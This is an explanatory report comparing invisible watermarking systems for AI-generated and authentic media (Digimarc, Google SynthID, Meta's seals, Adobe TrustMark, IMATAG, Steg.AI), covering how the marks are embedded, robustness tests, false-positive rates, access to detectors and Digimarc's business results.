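# Digimarc and other AI-era watermarking systems: SynthID, Meta, Adobe TrustMark, IMATAG and Steg.AI

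## What the watermark says: Digimarc's identifiers and AI-origin labels

An invisible watermark is a signal hidden in a picture, sound recording, video or text that software can read but people cannot perceive. Invisible watermarks came into commercial use in the 1990s, when the internet made copying easy and owners of pictures wanted a way to claim them. Generative AI has given them a second use, because they can help people find out where a convincing image or voice came from. Digimarc, an Oregon company, has sold watermarks to businesses since the 1990s. Other companies with watermarking systems now include Google (SynthID), Meta, Adobe (TrustMark) and smaller specialists such as IMATAG and Steg.AI.

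Each system needs two programs, an encoder that writes the mark and a detector that looks for and reads it. The bits the mark carries are its payload. One bit is enough for a yes or no, while 32 bits can distinguish about 4.3 billion items.

Metadata, the older way to describe a file, is information stored alongside the content, such as the date, the camera or the photographer's name. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, publishes an open standard for a stricter kind of metadata. Under this standard, a file comes with a manifest, a record of where the content came from and what tools changed it, which the issuer signs cryptographically. The public name for these records is Content Credentials. The signature lets software detect later changes to the manifest, but it can't stop anyone from deleting the manifest.

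Deletion of metadata is common and usually innocent. A social network that receives a photograph will often compress it again and write a new file, which may not include the old file's metadata. A screenshot loses it too. Riley McCormack, then Digimarc's chief executive, emphasized this weakness in *The need for standardization and ubiquity in the use of digital watermarks* (2023), a paper he wrote for a US Senate forum on AI and copyright. He argued that anyone can strip metadata and replace it with false metadata, and that signing makes neither any harder. He was right about stripping but overstated the case on replacement, because a forger who attaches a new manifest still cannot sign it with a news agency's key.

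A watermark is part of the pixels or the sound, so it stays with every copy unless processing destroys it. If the payload is an identifier, software can read it from a file whose manifest has been stripped and use it to look up the manifest in a database. The C2PA calls a watermark used this way a soft binding.

### An identifier or a label

Customers use Digimarc Validate, the company's product for digital media, to watermark a picture before publishing it. The watermark's payload contains a number that has no meaning by itself, but a detector can use it to look up the owner, copyright terms and origin that the customer recorded for that picture.

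SynthID instead mainly indicates that Google's AI made or edited the item. Fstoppers' *Google Adds Watermarks to AI Photos* describes how Google first marked images from its Imagen generator, then began marking photographs edited with Reimagine, an AI feature in Google Photos. Adding or removing a person or a large object triggers the mark, but a slight colour change may not. Meta likewise uses Content Seal mainly to label its own AI output.

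Identifiers and AI-origin labels rely on information from different parties. An identifier points to a record whose detail and accuracy depend on whoever registered the item, and somebody has to keep the database running for the record to remain available. An AI-origin label comes from the operator of the AI system, which knows for certain that its own software produced or changed the file.

Identifiers and AI-origin labels overlap. A designer can reserve one bit of a payload to mark content as AI-made and use the rest as a serial number. An identifier can also lead to a manifest that names an image generator as the source. McCormack wanted marks on synthetic content to convey both its provenance and the use of AI, and Fstoppers notes that SynthID's code could eventually indicate which model or tool was involved. Digimarc and Google differ here mostly because of how each company has chosen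 to use its mark, and much less because of what a watermark can technically hold.

### A photograph and an AI image without their metadata

Suppose a news agency photographs a flooded street, marks the picture with a Digimarc identifier and files a manifest for it. Somebody else uses Google's image generator to make a picture of a flooded street, and it comes with a SynthID mark. Both pictures pass through a social network and a few group chats and reach a viewer's phone with no metadata. Suppose too that the viewer can use both companies' detectors, which is a large assumption in practice.

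Digimarc's detector finds the identifier in the photograph and retrieves the agency's record. The viewer now knows that the picture derives from one the agency registered, and can see when and under whose name, but not whether it has been altered since. McCormack considers it a strength of watermarks that they can remain readable after an image is heavily damaged or manipulated. A copy into which somebody has pasted a floating car may therefore lead to the same genuine record, and the viewer has to compare the copy with the original to notice the change. The viewer also has to rely on the agency's word that the street and the date are right.

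Google's detector finds SynthID in the other picture, so the viewer learns that Google's AI made or changed it. The label does not identify the person who asked for the picture or show whether that person meant to fool anyone. It also does not prove that there was no flood. If a resident had photographed a real flood and used Reimagine to remove a neighbour from the picture, it would carry the same label.

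With the detectors swapped, neither finds a mark. Google's result for the agency's photograph is what a genuine photograph would produce, but it fits equally well with an image from another company's generator, a Google image whose mark did not survive, or a Google edit too small to trigger a mark. Digimarc's detector finds nothing in the AI image, but it would also find nothing in nearly all personal photographs. A missing mark is informative only where somebody has reason to expect one. For example, if the agency marks every picture it publishes, an unmarked picture with its credit line is suspicious.

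### Digimarc's case against labelling only AI output

Digimarc's executives argue from that ambiguity. Fstoppers quotes Ken Sickles, the company's chief product officer, as warning that watermarking only AI content would not prove what is authentic. He said most AI-generated media serves harmless purposes and anyone who means harm can pick a tool that adds no watermark, so the labels would end up mostly on harmless images.

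McCormack's Senate paper gives a longer version, which comes down to four premises:

1. Bad actors will always have access to generators that do not comply with any marking rule.
2. No single layer of security is infallible, least of all when breaking it pays well.
3. Nobody has ever built a trustworthy system of authenticity by marking only the inauthentic items.
4. Patchy marking produces false certainty, which can do much more damage than uncertainty.

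He concludes that people who make non-synthetic content also need easy access to watermarks, and that detectors for both kinds of mark must be widely available, because a message has no value if nobody receives it.

The first premise is hard to dispute, because anyone with a suitable computer can run an openly published image model and remove the step that adds a mark. The third fits items such as banknotes and passports, where the genuine article carries the security features. But a small number of issuers control those items, and everybody expects to find the features on them. Photographs have no such issuers, and billions of honest ones carry no mark, so a programme of marking real content would still leave viewers unsure about unmarked pictures for many years.

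McCormack proposed a drastic remedy for this difficulty. He wanted manufacturers to put encoders and detectors into phones, computers, tablets, servers and televisions through an ordinary software update, which he thought could reach billions of devices within weeks. This would also have created a large market for a company that sells watermarks. His proposal leaves open who would vouch for the marks. If everyone has an encoder for authentic content, dishonest people can use it to mark fabricated pictures, so a mark is only as reliable as the check on the person who registered it. Fstoppers quotes the digital rights group Access Now, which warns that compulsory watermarks could endanger privacy and free expression, and reports the worry that they could expose a whistleblower who needs anonymity. That worry applies more to an identifier tied to a person or device than to a label that only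 means "AI made this".

The main reply to Digimarc is that labels still identify most of the output of the large services that apply them, at least while the marks remain readable. Sickles's own first reason supports this reply, because if most AI images are harmless, most people making them have no motive to avoid a generator that marks its images. A system that a determined forger could easily evade can still be quite useful to a platform that wants to caption AI images or a developer who wants to keep them out of a training set.

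A hypothetical example shows how far each side is right. If 300 of 1,000 images are AI-made and 80 percent of those carry a readable label, an error-free detector catches 240. That leaves 60 AI images and 700 photographs unmarked, so the chance that an unmarked image is AI-made is about 8 percent, down from 30 percent for the whole pool. Now suppose the 1,000 images are about a contested event, and the makers of the 300 AI images want to deceive, so only 10 percent of those images carry a label. That leaves 270 AI images and 700 photographs unmarked, and the chance falls only to about 28 percent, so a missing label tells the viewer almost nothing about whether an image is AI-made.

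McCormack's fourth premise is about how viewers behave when they carry their confidence from the first pool over to the second. He offers no evidence for it, though it seems plausible. Digimarc is right on the narrower point that AI-origin labels cannot authenticate a real photograph. The further claim, that marking real content would close the gap, depends on trustworthy registration and near-universal adoption, and Sickles says AI labels lack such adoption.

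### Who pays for Digimarc's marks

Digimarc's customers pay to mark their own items, many of which are physical. Its longest-standing customer is the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, a consortium of central banks that has used the company's technology for more than 25 years to protect currency. The mark lets imaging software recognise a banknote and block copying, rather than serving as a serial number or an AI label.

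Digimarc now gives most of its attention to a gift card with a hidden mark, meant to stop thieves from draining cards in shops. According to the *Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), the grocery chain Schnucks has deployed the cards across 115 stores, and Digimarc is dealing with more than 31 large and midsized retailers in all, at stages from early talks to active rollouts. A consumer-goods manufacturer uses Digimarc's Digital Link platform for 45,000 products, connecting their product codes to web pages. Barchart's *Digimarc Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* also lists anti-counterfeiting customers in pharmaceuticals, food and drink, and consumer goods, as well as a global technology company that uses Digimarc to detect leaks of web content. The packaging business has been less steady. HolyGrail 2.0, a recycling programme that brought in $500,000 of service revenue in the first quarter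 of 2025, has ended, although demonstrations continue in Belgium and Germany.

These are small sums for a company that presents its technology as a foundation for trust in the AI era. The results Digimarc (2026) published on 13 August, compared with Barchart's first-quarter figures, show that the business was shrinking. Annual recurring revenue here means the yearly value of subscription fees in all the company's commercial contracts.

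| Millions of US dollars | Q2 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 8.0 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Subscription revenue | 4.6 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Service revenue | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Annual recurring revenue at quarter's end | 15.9 | 15.0 | 11.6 |

Recurring revenue fell because of two contracts. One, worth $3.1 million a year, expired in October 2025. The other shrank by $2.6 million in June 2026, after a government at the end of the supply chain changed its requirements and two projects collapsed. New and existing customers added a net $1.5 million. In May the company still expected recurring revenue to grow significantly in 2026, but by August it had given up that target.

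Digimarc had $8.8 million in cash and marketable securities on 30 June, down from $12.9 million six months earlier. It used only $1.0 million of free cash flow in the second quarter, so it was not about to run out of money, but it was planning to raise capital for a larger sales organisation. Digimarc usually reports its third quarter in November, so newer figures may be available.

Paul Carreiro, who had run the supply-chain software company Elemica, replaced McCormack as Digimarc's chief executive from 6 July 2026, and McCormack kept a seat on the board. Under McCormack the company had named three areas of focus: retail loss prevention, product authentication, and "digital trust and integrity", which includes provenance for online content. In this last area, Digimarc (2026) launched C2PA-based tools in May for recording and checking provenance in the work of AI agents, and in June Digimarc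 (2026) extended them to agent platforms from Google, Microsoft, Salesforce and others.

On his first earnings call, in August, Carreiro narrowed the company's focus. Retail and consumer goods would get dedicated sales teams, while Digimarc would rely mainly on partners to reach media and technology customers, pharmaceutical companies and most government customers other than the central banks. He told analysts that Digimarc was "not exiting the other industries" and called content provenance and the authentication of AI agents a potentially "category-defining" opportunity that might grow as Europe enforces its AI Act, but said the company was "not resourcing it as a primary vertical today". Digimarc still offers provenance tools, but a publisher thinking of relying on its identifiers for decades might reasonably ask how much effort the small company will put into them.

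Google and Meta earn most of their revenue from advertising, so they can fund watermarking whether or not anyone buys it. They can therefore mark the output of their own generators by default, while Digimarc would need a customer for each batch of items to reach the same scale. Google and Meta also choose what to mark according to their own needs. Google has a direct interest in recognising what its AI has made, but much less reason to keep a record for every news photograph that somebody else took.

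## How the marks are embedded and what they survive

Google can recognise a picture that its AI made only if the mark is still readable after the picture has been through a few apps. Whether the mark survives depends largely on how the encoder embedded it. Post-hoc watermarking adds the mark to a finished picture from any source. In-model watermarking alters the generator so that it produces marked pictures.

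### Training an encoder and a detector together

Engineers in the 1990s designed their marks by hand. Meta's *Video invisible watermarking at scale* (2025) names two of their usual tools, the discrete cosine transform and the discrete wavelet transform, which represent a picture as a sum of coarse and fine patterns. The encoder slightly strengthens or weakens chosen patterns, and the detector measures them. The designer has to foresee each kind of damage and build in a defence against it.

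Most recent systems use two neural networks instead, and training software repeats these steps until the networks work well together:

1. The encoder takes an unmarked picture and a random string of bits and produces a faint pattern, which the software adds to the picture.
2. The software damages the marked picture at random, for example by cropping, resizing, brightening or compressing it.
3. The detector receives only the damaged picture and outputs an estimate of each bit.
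4. The software computes an error score, which rises with every wrong bit and every visible change, and adjusts both networks slightly to lower it.

Because the damage happens between the encoder and the detector, training favours patterns that survive it. JPEG compression complicates this training. To adjust the encoder, the software must calculate how a small change in the pattern would affect the score, and JPEG's rounding breaks that calculation. *Pixel Seal* (Souček, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, gets around this by giving the detector an actual compressed picture but doing the calculation as if compression had changed nothing.

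The two parts of the score conflict because a stronger mark is easier to read but also easier to see. A longer payload makes the compromise harder, because more bits have to share the same small amount of hidden change.

### SynthID-Image

SynthID marks an image after it has been generated, though descriptions often say that the marking happens during generation. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes a post-hoc encoder that runs on the finished picture and needs no access to the generator. The confusion may have started with SynthID's text version, which does work during generation, by influencing the choice of words.

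Google chose this post-hoc design mostly for practical reasons. It has many generators and keeps replacing them, so giving each its own in-model mark would mean running many detectors. One post-hoc mark covers them all, and the payload can distinguish between them. This adds some processing and slightly changes every picture, whereas certain in-model methods don't reduce quality, though they can make a generator's output less varied. Google can improve the detector at any time, but it must keep recognising every version of the mark already in circulation. By October 2025 it had marked more than ten billion images and video frames.

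The published results are for SynthID-O, a variant offered to partners, which writes 136 bits into a 512-by-512-pixel image. Gowal and colleagues applied 30 everyday changes to 10,000 photographs and set each detector to a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. The table shows the share of marked images that each detector still found, for four of the detectors. WAM (Watermark Anything) is a Meta model that can mark separate areas of a picture.

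| | SynthID-O | WAM | Video Seal 1.0 | TrustMark-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payload (bits) | 136 | 32 | 256 | 100 |
| Changes of random strength (%) | 100.0 | 90.6 | 88.8 | 78.8 |
| Changes at their harshest (%) | 99.7 | 83.4 | 76.8 | 68.8 |
| Harshest geometric changes (%) | 100.0 | 76.0 | 51.7 | 25.8 |
| Harshest combinations (%) | 98.1 | 56.0 | 31.2 | 21.5 |

Compression and added noise barely affected any of the four systems. Geometric changes, such as crops and rotations, accounted for most of the difference between them. SynthID-O also did best when human raters looked for visible flaws in marked and unmarked pictures.

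Google ran this test itself, using a list of changes it had drawn up while developing SynthID, and left the rival models on their default settings. SynthID-O had therefore probably been trained more on these changes. A network can fail on nearly all rotated pictures if it was trained without any, so part of the gap may come from which changes each team chose to train for.

Finding a mark is also easier than reading it. Under the harshest combinations, SynthID-O's detector still found 98 percent of the marks but got only 89 percent of the payload bits right, or about 14 wrong out of 136. That detection rate is good enough for an AI-origin label, but an identifier works only if every bit is right or the wrong ones can be corrected.

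### Marks built into a generator

Stable Signature, published in 2023 by Pierre Fernandez and colleagues at Meta and the French institute Inria, is the best-known in-model method for images. It applies to latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, which first generate a compressed description of a picture, the latent, and then use an image decoder to turn the latent into pixels. Meta says Stable Signature roots the watermark in that decoder.

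The researchers first train an encoder and a detector, then discard the encoder. Next they choose a fixed 48-bit signature and fine-tune the image decoder, which means training it a little further. This training rewards the decoder when the detector can read the signature in its images, and penalises it when the images differ from what the original decoder would have produced. The rest of the generator is unchanged.

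This matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Users can delete a separate marking step, but Stable Signature has none, because the weights produce pictures that are already marked. A developer can also give each customer a copy with its own signature and later trace a picture to the copy that made it. Every picture from one copy has the same signature, though, so it cannot identify individual pictures. A later Meta method, Dist Seal, also trains the mark into open-source models, and Meta reports that working on latents makes it 20 times faster than methods that work on pixels.

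None of these methods, in-model or post-hoc, can be relied on to stop a skilled, determined person from removing the mark, so robustness figures are best read as describing how well marks survive ordinary handling.

### How many matching bits are enough

Stable Signature's detector extracts 48 bits from any picture, marked or not, and counts how many agree with the signature. A detector that insisted on all 48 would fail after slight damage, so it has to tolerate some errors. Suppose it accepts 41 or more matches. If each bit extracted from an unmarked picture is like the toss of a fair coin, the chance of a false positive is

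P = [C(48,41) + C(48,42) + … + C(48,48)] / 2^48 = 87,825,941 / 281,474,976,710,656 ≈ 0.00000031

where C(48,41) is the number of ways to pick which 41 bits match. Chance alone would pass about 3.1 unmarked images in ten million, or about 310 in a billion. Accepting 40 matches instead would raise the rate more than fivefold, to about 1.7 in a million.

Those figures are for one signature. If a developer has issued 100,000 signatures and the detector compares a picture with all of them, an unmarked picture has about a 3 percent chance of matching at least one. Systems that identify customers or individual pictures therefore need longer payloads or stricter thresholds than systems that only detect whether a picture is marked.

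The two research teams disagree about whether to treat the extracted bits as fair coin tosses. Souček and colleagues count the coin-toss calculation as an advantage of multi-bit marks, since it gives a false-positive rate without careful calibration on unmarked pictures. Gowal and colleagues at Google reply that the bits usually do not behave like fair coins, and they set their threshold from real unmarked images. Google's approach seems safer for any service whose results could damage somebody's reputation. If the bits extracted from pictures of clear skies, for example, tend toward certain values, many such pictures could come close to the signature without being marked.

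Rates this low are hard to measure, however. A tester would need to run about ten million unmarked images without one false alarm to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 3 in ten million. The 0.1 percent rate in Google's comparison is more than 3,000 times the rate in the 48-bit example. It is convenient for comparing models but much too high for scanning a social network, because it would flag a million of every billion unmarked images.

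### Video Seal and Pixel Seal

Meta released Video Seal in 2024 with a 96-bit payload, which increased to 256 bits in version 1.0. Its successor, Pixel Seal, also carries 256 bits and differs mainly in its training. Earlier systems measured visibility with formulas such as the average change per pixel, which give a smudge in a blue sky the same score as one in a hedge, where it is harder to see. Pixel Seal replaces these formulas with a third network, a discriminator, which learns to distinguish marked pictures from unmarked ones.

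Training starts with a strong, visible mark and at first penalizes only wrong bits. Once the detector reads the bits well, training adds the discriminator and gradually cuts the mark to a fifth of its starting strength. The last stage continues training at that strength. When the team began with a weak mark or used the discriminator from the start, the detector got only 50 percent of the bits right, no better than guessing.

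Computing a new pattern for every frame of a video is slow, but marking only some of the frames can cause flicker and leaves the mark vulnerable to video compression. Video Seal computes a pattern once every few frames and copies it onto the frames that follow, which is fast but can leave faint ghosting. Pixel Seal instead averages the encoder's high-level features over neighbouring frames, four at a time in Meta's tests, and then finishes the pattern for each frame separately. Souček and colleagues report that one version of this method ran 2.2 times as fast as marking each frame from scratch.

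They also tested a combination of cropping, a brightness change and JPEG compression on 1,000 pictures from Meta AI. Pixel Seal's detector recovered 91 percent of the bits, against 69 percent for Video Seal 1.0 and 54 percent for TrustMark-Q. On video, with the common H.264 format in place of JPEG, Pixel Seal's figure fell to about 70 percent. A serial number with 77 of its 256 bits wrong would be unreadable. But under the coin-toss assumption, an unmarked video would match that well only about once in ten billion times, so a yes-or-no label could still survive.

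### TrustMark's variants and error correction

Adobe's TrustMark is a post-hoc system with a 100-bit payload, built mainly to carry identifiers. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using TrustMark with C2PA* shows how to use the mark as a soft binding for a C2PA manifest, with a random identifier as the payload.

Adobe offers several variants of TrustMark that balance invisibility and robustness differently. Variant P is harder to see than variant Q, scoring 0.19 to Q's 1.66 on a Meta scale where 1 means that 75 percent of people would notice the change. But P is less robust. In Google's test, its detector found about 66 percent of marks after changes of random strength, 12 percentage points fewer than Q's.

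TrustMark uses part of its 100-bit payload for error correction, because an identifier with one wrong bit leads to the wrong record or to none. It uses BCH codes, which add check bits calculated from the data so that software can find and fix a limited number of errors. One setting leaves 61 bits for the identifier and can correct 5 errors. A more robust setting, BCH_SUPER, leaves 40 bits and can correct 8. Four of the 100 bits record which setting is in use.

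Google's figures for TrustMark-Q suggest that error correction helps when a picture has light damage, but not when the detector can no longer line up the mark. After added noise, about 1 percent of the bits were wrong, which either setting could easily repair. After geometric changes, the average was about 31 percent, or some 29 errors in the 96 data and check bits, far more than either setting can repair.

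### Reuters' test of Content Seal

Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026), published on 7 July, says that Content Seal's signal stays intact "even when cropped, compressed, resized, or screenshotted". Three days later, Reuters reported a test of that claim (Vyas and Davis, 2026, *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped*). According to GDN Online's copy of the story, Meta's detector recognised all 40 of the original Muse Image pictures but missed 55 percent of them after they were cropped to about a third to a half of their original size.

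That is 22 pictures out of 40. With so small a sample, the true rate for crops like these could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 69 percent, but even 40 percent is hard to reconcile with Meta's announcement. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that the watermark was designed to survive common edits, though heavy cropping might destroy the signal. But cutting a picture in half to remove a bystander or fit a phone screen is a fairly common edit.

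The misses also undermine Meta's guidance to users. Engadget's *Meta built an AI detection tool to ID images and video created* quotes Meta's help page as saying that a negative result makes it "unlikely" that the image was made or edited with Meta AI, but a negative result is weak evidence for a heavily cropped picture. The tool did better in Engadget's own trial, where it found the mark in screenshots.

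Pixel Seal did well on crops in Meta's research, but it is unclear whether Content Seal uses it. Meta did not explain in its announcement how Content Seal embeds its mark. The company told Engadget that the version in Muse Image is proprietary, although it had earlier released open-source versions of the technology. Reuters' result is therefore not evidence against Pixel Seal, whose own results can't be used to predict how Content Seal should perform.

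### Digimarc, IMATAG and Steg.AI

The specialist companies have disclosed some of their ideas, but their commercial encoders are proprietary. Digimarc's patents go back to the 1990s, when its founder, Geoffrey Rhoads, described spreading a faint noise-like pattern over a whole picture and detecting it by comparing the picture with the known pattern. Later patents add a second signal, similar to a set of alignment marks, which the detector uses to work out how far somebody has rotated or resized a copy. It corrects for these changes before reading the payload. This hand-designed method addresses the geometric changes that caused the neural systems so much trouble in Google's test. Digimarc's current products may work differently from what its patents describe.

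IMATAG, a French company, has publicly released several models, including one based on Stable Signature. Gowal and colleagues note that IMATAG's proprietary service seems to focus on tracking content and identifying leaks, so the public model may be a poor guide to what paying customers get.

Steg.AI's main public paper is *Light Field Messaging* (2019), by Eric Wengrowski, later a co-founder of the company, and Kristin Dana. They wanted a phone to read a hidden message from a photograph of a screen. Screens and cameras distort colour and shape in ways that are hard to express as formulas, so they trained a network to imitate the distortion, using about a million photographs from 25 pairs of cameras and displays. They then placed that network between the encoder and the detector while training them. Steg.AI may have changed its method since 2019.

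Neither Google's comparison nor Meta's includes Digimarc, IMATAG or Steg.AI, and the vendors' own figures are not comparable because each vendor chooses its own pictures and edits. Results for InvisMark, a Microsoft model that both Google and Meta tested, show how much those choices matter. In Google's tests with combined changes, InvisMark's detector recovered 57 percent of the bits and TrustMark-Q's recovered 74 percent. In Meta's, InvisMark reached 94 percent and TrustMark-Q only 54. A buyer choosing between Digimarc and SynthID would need somebody to test both on the same pictures, with the same edits and false-positive rate.

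## Who can read the mark: open and restricted detection

Whoever ran that test would need both detectors, and companies differ widely in how much access they give outsiders. The most open developers publish the detector's code and weights, so anyone can run it on their own computer. Other companies keep the detector on their servers and offer a public page or app for checking individual files. Some also offer a programming interface (API) that lets other companies' software submit files automatically, though sometimes only selected partners may use it. The most restrictive companies let only licensed customers read the mark.

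A company can do several of these at once. The table shows the position in late 2026.

| System | Widest access to the detector | What stays restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe TrustMark | Published code and weights | Nothing needed to read the identifier |
| Meta's Stable Signature and Video Seal | Published code and weights | Signatures or retrained detectors that a developer keeps private |
| Google's SynthID for images | Gemini, Search and Chrome | Code, weights and a more detailed portal |
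| SynthID marks in OpenAI's output | Public page and API | Code, weights and high-volume use |
| Meta's Content Seal | Public page | Code and weights |
| Digimarc | Customer licence, with free readers for some purposes | Code and reading in Validate |
| IMATAG and Steg.AI | Commercial service | Detectors for the commercial marks |

### Checking tools and their terms

TrustMark is the clearest example of open detection. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *TrustMark JavaScript example* decodes watermarks from TrustMark's Q variant on the user's machine, so a journalist can check a sensitive picture without sending it to anyone.

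Stable Signature and Video Seal are open too, but anyone using their detectors has to know which bits to expect. Gowal and colleagues assumed in their comparison that the tester already knew them. A developer can therefore use the public software and still restrict who can detect its mark by keeping the bits secret.

Google has not published a detector for SynthID images. In *SynthID Detector*, Kohli (2025) announced a portal that highlights the parts of a file most likely to carry the mark and a waitlist for journalists, media professionals and researchers. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, surveyed the available tools after the summer of 2026 and found the portal still limited to early testers and journalists, although anyone can upload a picture or video to Gemini and ask whether AI made it (EBU, 2026). People had used Gemini's check 50 million times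 by May 2026, according to PPC Land.

OpenAI also marks its output with SynthID and has a page that checks images, audio files and PDFs for both the watermark and C2PA metadata. Developers can run the same check through an API and apply for higher usage limits. Meta's checking page accepts images, audio and video, or a link to online content.

Digimarc's rules for reading its watermarks depend on who is reading them and why. Reading marks in Validate requires a subscription, and Digimarc's *Validate FAQs* (2023) said that customers who cancel can no longer use it to read marks they have already added. Under Digimarc's *Terms of Service* (2024), the licence is revocable, customers may not reverse engineer the software, and the company can discontinue any service without liability.

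Some Digimarc readers are free to the public. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *How the U.S. Embassy in Guinea fights misinformation with digital watermarks* describes a page where anyone can check whether a picture came from the embassy. At the time of that interview, the page read only Digimarc's watermarks. Digimarc also has a phone app that reads its marks. In *C2PA and Digital Watermarks* (2024), the company offered free embedding and detection tools to device makers, chip makers and content creation platforms. Customers can build Digimarc's decoders into their own equipment, so restricted detection does not always mean sending files to the vendor.

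IMATAG has released some models openly, but its commercial service is proprietary. Steg.AI's entry in the C2PA's list of watermarks is named "ai.steg.api", which suggests that software reads the mark through the company's API. A customer of either company should check whether the contract lets it keep reading marks after it stops paying.

### Open-source software without open detection

To read a watermark independently, a person needs the detector's code, its weights, and any secret key or signature it uses. Publishing one of these does not help much if a company withholds the others.

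Digimarc published the source code of its Chrome extension, but the version announced in *Validate Content Credentials from your Browser* (2023) didn't read watermarks. It used an open library to check the manifests attached to pictures, and Digimarc planned to add watermark reading later.

A later demonstration with Adobe did include watermarks. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Digital watermarking for interoperable and durable Content Credentials* explains that open-source code first identifies whose watermark is present. The browser then loads a "proprietary or open source app" to read it. The reader for Digimarc's mark is probably proprietary. Digimarc has a public code page with kits for scanning its marks, but it supplies the mobile kit under its own licence agreement, which bans reverse engineering. That ban would make little sense for an open reader.

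Meta's research code causes a similar confusion. Outsiders can study Meta's research models in detail, and anyone can download Video Seal and read the marks its encoder writes. But Muse Image pictures carry a proprietary version of Content Seal. Video Seal's detector would probably find nothing useful in them, because a neural detector learns the patterns of the encoder it trained with. Outsiders have to use Meta's web page to check its products.

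Google released SynthID's text watermarking method as open source in 2024, but not its image detector. Outsiders still cannot use the text code to check whether Gemini wrote a passage. These watermarks slightly favour certain words according to a secret scheme, and Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, explains that the detector must know the details of that scheme. Other developers can use Google's code with their own keys to watermark and detect their own models' text.

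### The case for open detectors

An outsider who uses a company's checking page has to trust the company to report the result honestly and handle the file properly. Srinivasan's criteria for a good detector include not requiring such trust. Proper handling of the file matters most to a reporter with a leaked photograph. Digimarc (2023) said that Validate kept uploaded files for 48 hours, which is reasonable for a stock photographer but may be too long for the reporter.

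Public detectors also let outsiders measure errors. Google could test TrustMark, Video Seal and the other rivals on 10,000 photographs because their developers had published the models. Reuters tested 40 pictures through Meta's web page. Confirming a very low false-positive rate requires about ten million unmarked images, which would take more than three years to upload at one every ten seconds. Unless the companies with the most widely used detectors give testers special access, only they can measure how often those detectors wrongly flag a genuine photograph.

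If a vendor closes or changes course, a published detector still works on any computer that has a copy. Digimarc's customers, by contrast, depend on a small company that reserves the right to end its services. Publishing the detector helps less when the watermark carries an identifying number, because the number is useless without the database. An AI-origin label needs no database, so an open detector would preserve more of its value, but Google and Meta keep the detectors for their labels closed.

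### What attackers gain from a detector

Companies that restrict detection argue that unlimited access would help people erase or forge marks. The claim about erasure is well supported. An attacker who has the detector's weights can calculate which tiny change to each pixel would lower the detection score, apply the changes and repeat until the detector finds no mark. Gowal and colleagues consider this particularly easy against open models, where a single pattern may work on many pictures.

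An attacker without the weights can submit many slightly altered copies to the detector and keep the changes that weaken detection, or train a substitute network and attack that instead. Limits on access slow both approaches. Releasing one model can also make related private models easier to attack, because an attack developed on the public model may transfer to them. That would be a good reason for Meta to publish research models but use different ones in its products.

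A closed detector may not keep marks safe. An attacker can have another generative model redraw the picture, which may remove the mark without access to the detector. Google made SynthID resist weaker versions of this attack, but Gowal and colleagues say that perfect security is impossible and aim only to make outside attacks too expensive to run at scale.

Alosh Denny, an independent developer, reported in March 2026 that he had found regular patterns in about 123,000 Gemini images and disrupted them without visible damage. PPC Land notes that nobody has independently replicated the work. Denny's figure of a 91 percent drop in "phase coherence" measures how regular the pattern is, not how often Google's detector misses it. Still, he worked without the detector's code. Google's public check in Gemini also lets an attacker test whether an attempt worked, although probably not at the volume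 an automated attack would need.

Forgery depends more on access to the encoder. Anyone can use TrustMark's public encoder to write an identifier into a picture. SynthID's encoder is private, and Google trained it to fit each mark to its picture, so a pattern copied from one image should not work on another. But someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph may be able to do it without forgery, by editing the photograph with Google's own tools, which add a real SynthID mark if the edit is large enough.

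Google has a stronger case for restricting detection than Adobe does. Most metadata is lost innocently, so a mark meant to restore Content Credentials mainly has to survive careless processing, and an open detector does not make that harder. A label identifying content as AI-generated is a more attractive target, because a deceiver benefits directly from erasing it. But a deceiver could also use a generator that adds no mark, which limits how much Google gains by keeping its detector closed.

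### Rate limits, keys and signed records

The simplest compromise is to limit how many files each user can check. This slows attackers, but it slows auditors just as much unless the company exempts them. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* includes such exemptions. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), signatories must normally offer detection for free, but smaller providers may charge for heavy use if their costs are substantial. Regulators, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and civil society groups get free access without volume limits.

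The Code does not require open detection, however. The law firm Philip Lee lists a web API, downloadable software and a published specification as acceptable ways to provide detection. Another firm, PLMJ, says that signatories will restrict less reliable tools, such as detectors for watermarks in free-form text, to specialists. An untrained user could harm a student or an employee by accusing them based on a single result from such a tool.

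Secret keys can help against forgery. If a company derives its valid payloads from a private key, a forger with the public encoder can write any bits but does not know which ones will pass. The forger could still copy a payload from a genuine picture. Gowal and colleagues suggest that the company also store a compact numerical description of each image it generates and accept a mark only if the picture matches one of these descriptions. Storage costs money, though, and accidental matches become more common as the database grows, so the company would have to delete old entries. Neither measure stops anyone from erasing a mark.

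Ideally, anyone could verify a mark but only the owner could create one. Digital signatures work this way, and the same team wants to use them for public detection. But a common type of signature takes 512 bits, nearly four times SynthID-O's payload, and verification fails if even one bit is wrong.

TrustMark avoids that problem by keeping the signature outside the picture, in a manifest stored in Adobe's online repository. The watermark carries an identifier that links to this manifest. If a forger invents an identifier, it will probably match no record. If a forger copies one, it will link to the signed record of a different picture, and viewers can spot the switch by comparing the two. This is sensible for publishers as long as viewers make that comparison and Adobe keeps the repository running.

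### What a negative result means

OpenAI draws no firm conclusion when its tool finds nothing, and explains on its help page that the file could still come from one of its products. The file may be older than the marks or come from an unsupported product, or editing may have damaged the watermark after a website removed the metadata. An audio clip may be too short. Meta is less cautious, advising that a negative result makes Meta AI an "unlikely" source.

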